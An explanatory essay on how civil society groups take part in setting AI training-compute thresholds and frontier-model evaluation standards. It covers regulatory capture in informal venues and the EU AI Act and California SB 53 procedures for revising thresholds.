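# Civil society participation in setting standards for AI training compute and frontier model evaluation

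## What is being decided, and how civil society groups can take part

Governments, companies and standards bodies spent much of 2026 arguing over whether outsiders must test a newly trained AI model before its release, and whether anyone may stop the release if the results are bad. They mostly argued about *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Civil society has a stake in these decisions but only a partial say in them. The term covers organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, consumer groups, trade unions and nonprofit research institutes.

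Five large American developers disagree about what the rule should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares their policy statements. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and to block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would expand an existing US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into the central testing body, but leaves open whether that office could halt anything. Google proposes a kind of *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds and runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. The government would supervise this body, and developers would certify themselves to it before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Microsoft favoured licences in a 2023 blueprint. Meta rejects pre-release review because it says a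 delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead. It would instead give the government models that are still being trained.

### Measurement and judgement

Suppose a legislature requires any model trained with more than a set amount of computing to pass a test, before release, of whether it can help someone develop biological weapons. Part of this rule is about measurement. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). A *compute threshold* is the amount above which extra duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers sets one at 10²⁶. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished and can be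 tested. But it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, so lawmakers usually use thresholds to decide who has to run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

The rest of the rule is a matter of judgement, including the choice of biological weapons over discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. *Purpose of evaluation*, published in 2024 by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats how to design a test for unlawful discrimination, and on what data, as a technical question. It treats what counts as problematic discrimination as a normative question, which law and custom in housing, employment or finance have to settle.

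Even the pass mark is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how the regulator weighs the harm from releasing a dangerous model against the loss from holding back a safe one. Call these *H* and *D*, and let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. The expected loss is *pH* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*D* from blocking it, so a regulator who wants the lowest expected loss blocks the release whenever *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). The cut-off is 10% if the harm is nine times the loss from delay, and 1% if it is 99 times the loss.

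Better evaluations improve the estimate of *p*, but they do not measure *H* or *D*. When Meta warns that America could lose its lead, it is in effect claiming that *D* is very large. The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. The developer and its customers bear most of the loss from delay, while a disaster may harm people who never used the model. Anyone who thinks commercial gain cannot offset that kind of harm will object to adding these losses at all, and test results cannot resolve that objection.

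Much of the detail ends up in *standards*, which are agreed written specifications of how to measure, do or document something. A standard might define which operations count towards training compute, or set how many attempts a model gets at each test problem. The number of attempts determines how rare a dangerous answer can be before the test is likely to miss it. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a test with ten attempts will catch it about 1% of the time, and a test with a thousand attempts about 63% of the time.

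Companies may ignore a standard until a law or a contract relies on it. A regulation can name a standard and make it compulsory, but the European Union usually takes a different approach. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a *provider* (the AI Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the market) that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Providers can prove compliance in other ways, but these are slower and less certain, so in practice the committee that writes the standard decides much of what providers do to comply with the law.

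Some of that text comes from *formal standards bodies* such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Europe's CEN-CENELEC, which publish their rules on membership, drafting, comment and voting. The rest comes from *informal venues*, which shape standards without binding public rules on who may join, how they reach decisions or what they publish. Powerful participants tend to do well there. The worry is *capture*, where rule-making comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public.

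### The routes in

Answering a consultation is the easiest way to take part. A group needs no invitation, only someone who can read a technical draft and write a reply before the deadline. A US federal agency making a binding rule must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't, but no such duty applies to a voluntary framework. Groups also depend on officials to hold a consultation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, rights groups objected in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not adequately consulted the public, even though the changes went far beyond technical ones.

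Joining a standards committee lets a group work much more directly on the wording. It requires a knowledgeable person's time over several years, plus travel and often membership fees. A full member can propose text and help approve it, though in ISO the formal votes belong to national standards bodies, so a group has to persuade its own country's delegation first. A liaison or observer seat requires less but gives less influence, because the holder can usually read drafts and comment on them but cannot vote.

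Governments also appoint outside experts and representatives. Taking part this way costs a civil society group little money, but the appointing authority chooses the members, sets the timetable and may ignore their advice. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum that includes both civil society and industry. In April 2026, eight months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European consumer organisation BEUC and others protested at the delay and limited transparency in setting up the forum (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*).

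A nonprofit with technical staff can run evaluations itself. This is a form of *third-party assessment*, which means testing or auditing by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. The work requires scarce skills, money for computing and the developer's permission for any access beyond the public product. Demand is growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Officials may then decide who qualifies to do them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* came from a workshop the EU's AI Office held on this question.

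Judging by the public record, bad test results have so far given testers little power. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, November 2026) examines 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It extracts 1,120 findings and classes 211 as adverse, meaning that they pointed to a credible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. Of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company tied to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, which outsiders cannot check, so 86% is better read as an upper limit on inaction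 than as an estimate of it.

Evaluators who depend on permission also have a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the hope of being invited back can influence a current evaluation, and that the evaluators' own independence standard cannot address this. Publishing scrutiny from the outside avoids the problem, because anyone can compare what companies release with what they promised. Pielemeier and colleagues did this when they noted that Meta's policy statement does not mention external audits. Such scrutiny has only indirect influence, and it is limited to what companies publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), attributes differences in disclosure norms to the different positions and interests of developers, outside evaluators, agencies and researchers. Published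 results may therefore be hard to compare.

Campaigning needs organisers and public attention, and it can raise questions that a consultation leaves out, including whether to build the models at all. In July 2026 a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco paused outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A photograph of the march heads the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, in which a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency calls for enforceable standards. Turning public attention into law is harder. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes a call for binding international safeguards by 2026, which more than 200 prominent figures backed in September 2025. A year later, other campaigners were still asking governments to begin negotiating an agreement.

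Going to court is slow and expensive, and a group needs a legal right to base its claim on, but a judgment is binding. In 2018, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four product-safety standards. They lost in the first court but won on appeal in 2024, when the Court of Justice of the European Union found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law. Winning access took more than five years, but the court's reasoning extends well beyond those four standards.

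### Groups that want different things

The open letters of 2026 show that civil society groups differ widely in what they ask for. The most sweeping is a joint statement of 29 September, published in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). It has more than 60 signatories, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories, who work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice and the environment, want an immediate worldwide stop to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. They object to a handful of companies deciding how much danger the public should accept, which is the judgement implicit in the pass mark for a model evaluation.

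Their conditions for lifting the moratorium go far beyond testing. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards. Companies would disclose safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. Executives would face civil and criminal liability for failures of human rights and environmental due diligence. Governments would ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control and strictly limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

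*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July, sounds similar but is much narrower. The signatories were more than 1,200 company employees (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), although two nonprofits helped to organise it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for preparations for a slowdown, not a slowdown now.

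Groups that test models mostly assume that development will continue and ask to see more of it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with the access of highly privileged employees, control over what they write, and protection from retaliation. Other critics of industry question the independence of such groups. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations are tied to AI companies through donors and through staff who move between the two.

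Rights groups also disagree. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* presents an October statement with about 80 endorsements, organised from Delhi and by the Global Network Initiative. Its backers say that new alarm about frontier models should not draw attention away from harms that researchers have documented for years, including biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers and surveillance. They prefer several linked initiatives to one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, whereas the moratorium's supporters want a binding global agreement.

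The harm that concerns trade unions most directly is harm to work, which a test for biological weapons does not address. Some unions have found unexpected allies. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. Consumer groups such as BEUC approach the subject through product safety and compensation.

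Open-source advocates often oppose restrictions. They defend *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model after release, so a power to block releases matters especially to these advocates. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* alongside Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA itself. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, summarises the argument that outsiders can examine open models and find their flaws, while closed models can fail in ways that nobody outside can detect. Alliances shift with the subject. AlgorithmWatch, which protested about the Advisory Forum, also signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), alongside the AI company Mistral.

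Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares the July employees' statement, the evaluators' letter, the October rights letter and a fourth document from researchers at two US think tanks. All four sets of signatories worry about the pace of AI and want independent oversight. Few people signed more than one, and the organisers worked separately at roughly the same time. Pielemeier has an interest in urging coordination because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the October letter, but the small overlap can be checked by counting names. One "civil society seat" on a committee therefore cannot represent the whole field. A government can find nonprofits that agree with it whether it is inclined to leave open models alone or to halt development.

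### Six questions for comparing cases

An invitation to take part can mean a vote or a web form. Six questions help to tell which.

1. Who could enter? Formal eligibility matters, and so do fees, deadlines, language and whether anyone announced the process at all.
2. Who drafted? Later participants mostly argue about changes to a text that somebody else has framed.
3. Who saw the texts and the models? A group may have the draft standard and still lack the access it needs to tell whether the tests in it work.
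4. Who paid? This covers the body's own budget and the salaries of the people in the room, since a company can assign staff for years and a small charity seldom can.
5. Who decided? The people who gave advice and the people who approved the final text are often different.
6. Did outside comments change the result? Answering this takes at least two versions of the text and some record of who asked for what. Where a company and a rights group both asked for the same change, its appearance in the final version is weak evidence that the rights group had any influence.

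## Why informal venues tend to favour powerful participants

Powerful members also do well in formal standards bodies, but weaker members can at least appeal to published rules if someone tries to exclude them. Informal venues have few such rules, so admission, the agenda and the handling of objections depend on the conveners and on what each participant can offer or withhold.

Most of the theory comes from research on relations between states, which increasingly work through informal bodies. *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, by Manulak and Snidal, reports that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations, which have neither a binding agreement nor a secretariat, has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990. The number of formal ones grew only from 320 to 340. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states choose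 informal organisations when they want speed, flexibility or weak enforcement, or when they are unsure what other states want.

This argument was developed for states of similar power, and it leaves open whether informal bodies favour the strong. There are signs both ways. Some participants use an informal body to block a formal one that might decide against them, but Brazil, Russia, India and China used an informal group of their own to bargain with more powerful states. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020) describes a similar split, in which established powers use such bodies to protect their privileges and rising powers use them to seek redistribution. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016) warns that if states' preferences and power drove the spread of informal bodies, many may be poorly suited to the problems they are supposed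 to solve.

Informality helps participants who can turn to another forum, so it does not automatically help the powerful. A civil society group is worse off than a weak state in this respect. Four governments can found a rival forum, but a charity left out of a meeting about model testing can only hold its own meeting without access to the models.

### Invitations and agendas

Suppose an AI company and two research institutes hold a workshop on how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The organisers want a usable result by the end of the week, so they invite people they know and expect to be constructive, and those people suggest others like themselves. Even if nobody intends to exclude anyone, this leaves out people who think the company should not be building the model at all, because inviting them seems unlikely to help produce a result. The participants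 publish a consensus they genuinely share, and a regulator that needs a ready-made method adopts it.

Personal ties can affect who is invited. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. The hire may have had nothing to do with the second seat, but outsiders had no published rule they could use to check how seats were allocated.

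A convener can also admit a group to a process and then move the work to meetings the group cannot attend. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long et al., 2024), a student study at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on interviews with civil society groups that had worked on the EU AI Act or on the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Civil society groups took an active part in the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty. Its successor, which negotiated the text, did much of its work in meetings that were mostly closed. Civil society observers heard the results in plenary sessions and had little time to agree on a response before the next deadline.

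Whoever writes the first draft can shape the agenda before discussion begins. If the draft is about how many attempts a model should get at each weapons question, a trade union that wants tests for workplace surveillance must first persuade the others to reopen the question of what to test. Several experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had set the agenda for regulators by publishing voluntary rules, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared arguing with them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

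### Time, knowledge and money

If a venue has six working groups, and each requires two hours of meetings and four hours of reading a week, following all six takes 36 hours a week, not counting time spent writing comments. A large developer can assign a specialist to each group. A charity with one person working on AI has to choose one group and will miss what the other five decide. A formal comment period at least gives that person a date to work towards, whereas participants in an informal venue can settle a point on any call.

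The groups that spoke to Ki and colleagues described this shortage. Volunteers did much of the work at one of them. Travel and legal help with drafting amendments were expensive. Attending meetings online avoided travel costs, but participants missed the conversations outside the official sessions, where much of the persuading happened. Some groups reached parliamentary assistants through messaging apps during the AI Act negotiations, but that access took years in Brussels to build. Ki and colleagues interviewed only six of the 17 organisations they contacted, and all 17 had already found a way into at least one of the two processes. The study therefore can't show what kept other groups out altogether, and it may understate the barriers.

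Knowledge of the models is spread even less evenly than time. A developer tests an unreleased model and decides which results to share. A committee that wants to write a rule then has to ask the developer whether the rule is workable. If the developer says a safeguard would ruin the product, the other members can only accept this or guess. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, firms know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it counts AI as a prime example. Experts in the study by Wei and colleagues described companies using this advantage. They said that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies picked out examples of responsible use that made regulation look less necessary.

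Civil society groups can seldom solve this problem by hiring technical staff, who cost too much. Many instead rely on academics, who have limited time and may themselves depend on industry for money or computing power. As the former staffer pointed out, a sponsor can support researchers who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind. Those researchers then have more time to publish and travel, so a convener looking for experts finds more of them.

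*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how ordinary such funding is. The report, which is about making AI rules fit together across countries, includes a plan for civil society. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for it, and two of its ten outside advisers worked at Microsoft. The report declares no conflicts of interest, and it lists "venue shopping" by multinational firms among the problems to solve, which a sponsor would be unlikely to dictate. Industry funding can still affect which reports get written, even when it doesn't change their conclusions.

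### Walking out, and leaving no trace

An informal venue usually can't compel anyone, so the value of its agreements depends on which participants keep them. Suppose a testing agreement among all the large developers would prevent 100 units of harm, but only 60 without the largest developer. If that developer threatens to leave, the others do better to accept any weaker version that still prevents more than 60. If a consumer group leaves, the venue loses only its claim to be inclusive. That loss can matter if several groups walk out together in public, but the threat of it rarely wins concessions worth 40 units.

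Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why weaker states tolerate informal influence in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The formal rules protect them in ordinary times. The weaker states let the most powerful state bend those rules when it cares most, because the organisation is worth more to them with that state as a member.

The same pressure affected negotiations over the Council of Europe's treaty. The United States took part only as an observer, but the negotiators badly wanted it to sign and ratify. According to the groups that Ki and colleagues interviewed, the United States pushed for separate treatment of public bodies and private companies, and the final text lets each country choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to its private sector. Companies can put similar pressure on governments by threatening to move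 their operations or withhold a product. They can also take a proposed standard to a more favourable venue, and venues competing for the same few developers have a reason to accommodate them.

All of this is harder to see when nobody keeps minutes. A group that missed a meeting can't answer the arguments made there, and a journalist can't compare what a company said inside with what it says in public. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Even official processes leave gaps in the record. One of the Geneva interviewees complained of seeing broad agendas without discussion points or minutes, and of sometimes learning a speaker's official position but not their name.

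### How much capture researchers have found

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it brings about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Their definition therefore excludes bad rules that officials would have written anyway and good rules that companies lobbied for.

The study drew on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. Two were with people who worked or had worked in Congress, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people in civil society, including think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

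| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
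| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the process | 1 |

The counts measure which tactics these experts had noticed when shown a list, not how often a tactic works. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Their main fear was weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the classic form of capture, in which large firms welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

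*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms of capture, with 249 instances from 100 news articles. The list is more useful as a catalogue than as a measurement, and the researchers say they did not try to quantify how far capture occurs. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that experts had compiled on capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. The coding also involved much judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35.

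Written comments to US federal agencies allow a more direct test of one theory of capture, that well-resourced firms win by overwhelming officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. Businesses filed more comments than any other kind of commenter, but civil society comments cited about 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Some civil society groups also relied heavily on their own work, making up 13 of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations.

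This fits the interviews, where only one expert mentioned information overload. Counting citations can't test the more popular explanations, because it doesn't detect what a company withheld or said in private. A company with good access to officials may also have little reason to write a careful public comment. Supplying more evidence doesn't necessarily bring more influence, either. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The comments do show that civil society groups can provide plenty of evidence when anyone is allowed to comment.

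### The case for informality

Formal negotiation can be so slow that it protects nobody. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) reports that states deposited around 35 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, 20 in the 2000s, and none between 2011 and 2013. Companies now release new frontier models every few months. A testing method that takes four years to agree may apply to a kind of model that nobody uses any more, and a rough method agreed in a few weeks could do more good.

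Secrecy also has legitimate uses. A developer that finds its model can help attackers break into power stations needs to tell the stations' defenders without showing attackers how to do it. It may also fear that a frank admission in published minutes will be used against it in a lawsuit. If every meeting is public, the developer can share less, leaving regulators and civil society less informed than if a few trusted people had heard the truth in private.

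Few people have the expertise to write these tests, and many of them work for the companies. A committee without that expertise may write tests that don't work. The former congressional staffer described a hearing at which ex-officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that served their employer. Excluding them would have kept out the helpful information along with the self-interested points.

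Informal talks can also produce agreement where formal ones have stalled, because governments can try out an idea without committing themselves. Vabulas and Snidal give the example of the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries recommend standards that have no legal force. National authorities then apply them in whatever way suits their own systems. A government that would never sign a treaty on model testing might still let its experts compare methods with a rival government's experts.

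Pauwelyn and colleagues go further and argue that informal lawmaking can be more legitimate than a treaty. Their project drew on 30 case studies, in which informal cooperation increasingly had to meet standards for who takes part, how the process runs and what it produces. They call the result "thick stakeholder consensus" and contrast it with the "thin" consent of states, which may sign a treaty without asking the people it affects. Their argument applies only to informal processes that meet these standards. They warn that informal structures can also become restrictive, and want them to be accountable to people outside the network who are affected by the results.

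Powerful participants can dominate formal bodies too. The European Parliament's committees heard civil society groups on the AI Act, and one coalition's position on banning mass surveillance won a vote there, but it was gone from the text after closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states. All of this followed the EU's official procedure. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), found that technical merit alone did not decide who won in international standard-setting. Firms did well when they learned of proposals early through their national standards systems and those systems presented a single position on their behalf. Company staff also outnumber everyone else on many standards committees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would attract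 pressure from AI companies and from established professions that AI threatens, such as law and health care.

Formal procedures are therefore worth having, but they solve only specific problems. A comment period helps a group with too few staff, and published minutes help one that was not at the meeting. Neither gives that group a technical expert or access to an unreleased model, or stops a large developer from threatening to leave.

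### Telling capture from expertise

Suppose a working group plans a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, companies object that this would cover harmless models, and the group raises it to 10²⁶. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and what companies wanted does not by itself prove capture. If the companies were right about the models, an honest panel of experts would have made the same change.

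Evidence about the models is a better guide. Outside testers could examine those trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If they find nothing dangerous, the companies' advice was sound, whatever their motives. If they find serious hazards, and the group had seen signs of them before it decided, expertise is a poor explanation for its decision. This test requires some agreement on the rule's purpose, which is hard to reach. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A fair test judges the group by the purpose it wrote down before the lobbying began.

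The remaining step is to show that influence caused the change. Dated drafts and a log of meetings would show whether the group changed its position before or after it heard from the companies, and whether the companies brought new evidence or only threatened to withdraw. Comparing how the group treated similar arguments from different people also helps. If it accepted a company's unpublished figures but required peer-reviewed research from a rights organisation, the quality of the evidence can't explain the difference. The comparison is most informative when companies disagree with one another, or when a developer's own data count against its interests, because then expertise and commercial interest predict different results.

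## Who sets training compute thresholds in the European Union and California

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission can change this threshold unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is part of a state law, SB 53, and changing it requires a new state law.

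### Counting the operations

To estimate training compute, *C*, a developer needs the number of *parameters* (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the number of *tokens* (the words and word fragments in the training data):

*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

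6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's line but only 38% of California's.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses on each token, because idle parameters perform no operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Counting all its parameters would incorrectly give 6.0 × 10²⁵.

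Outsiders can check a developer's estimate of training compute against its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips, and a company renting out that many would know about it.

People also disagree about which training to count. An introductory paragraph of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more computing. That argument is now much weaker because developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Their other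 argument still applies, which is that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring again each time would be impractical.

### Moving the European line

A provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A separate code of practice sets out much of the detail. The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It makes this case to the Commission, and the Act gives outside groups no part in the process.

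To change the threshold for everyone, the Commission must adopt a *delegated act*, a measure that can amend "non-essential" parts of an EU law. The threshold counts as non-essential, even though it determines which companies have the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the article sets no timetable.

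The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts designated by the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Either body can block the act within three months, or six if one of them extends the period, but neither can rewrite it.

Nobody in this procedure is required to consult trade unions or rights groups. The Commission normally posts draft delegated acts online for four weeks of public comment, but this is its own policy. A group may have more influence if it starts earlier, by approaching its own government's expert or members of the Parliament who might threaten to object.

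Governments have used their access. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. When the EU amended the AI Act in July, it left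 the threshold at 10²⁵.

A model below the compute threshold can still come under the same duties if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from a scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel has 60 members, who serve for two years and can issue an alert by simple majority. A third of them can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, though the Commission may refuse. Panel experts may also carry out model evaluations, which could give them access to the models.

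A researcher at a nonprofit can apply to join the panel, but only as an individual. Members must have no conflict of interest with AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone, including their employer. Outside groups can send the panel evidence. The panel publishes its opinions and the records of its hearings with stakeholders, so a group can check whether its evidence had any effect.

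Civil society organisations sit on the Advisory Forum. Rights groups protested in April about its slow start. The forum now has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Its legal basis, in the European Commission's *Article 67*, requires it to meet at least twice a year and lets it prepare opinions. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a staff member on the forum, calls it the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society.

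The forum could publish an opinion on the threshold, but it has no vote on a delegated act. It is also so large that one round of three-minute comments from every member would take almost nine hours, so a lot will depend on who drafts the opinions between meetings.

The Commission has the most freedom in setting a different threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The AI Act gives no figure for this, so the Commission put one in its guidelines. In April 2025 the European Commission (2025) asked the public to comment on its proposed definitions and on how to estimate training compute. The draft threshold was 10²² FLOP, according to a comparison of the draft and final versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the final threshold as 10²³ FLOP, combined with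 the ability to generate text, audio, images or video.

That change exempted some smaller models from even the basic documentation duties. It followed a public consultation, but the timing is weak evidence that the public comments caused it, because the Commission was also taking expert advice. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and JRC (2025) states that their work informed the guidelines. One of the experts' six reports was about compute thresholds. Companies, other commenters and these experts could each have persuaded the Commission.

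The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but providers have good reason to follow them because the Commission enforces those duties. They include a section on how the guidelines will be reviewed and an annex on training compute (European Commission, 2025). Parliament and the Council cannot veto revisions to the guidelines.

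### California's annual review

SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked three scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state. They released a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June.

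The draft report drew more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, an unusually even split. Some commenters called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. The final text moved towards the critics. It criticised relying on compute alone more strongly than the draft had, and put more weight on regular updates. Because the report summarises comments without naming who made them, nobody outside the group can tell whether companies or rights groups had more influence.

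Trade unions had less to gain from commenting. The scholars had taken the governor's request to be about frontier models and left out AI's effects on work. When commenters raised the labour economy and worker training, the report listed those subjects as out of scope.

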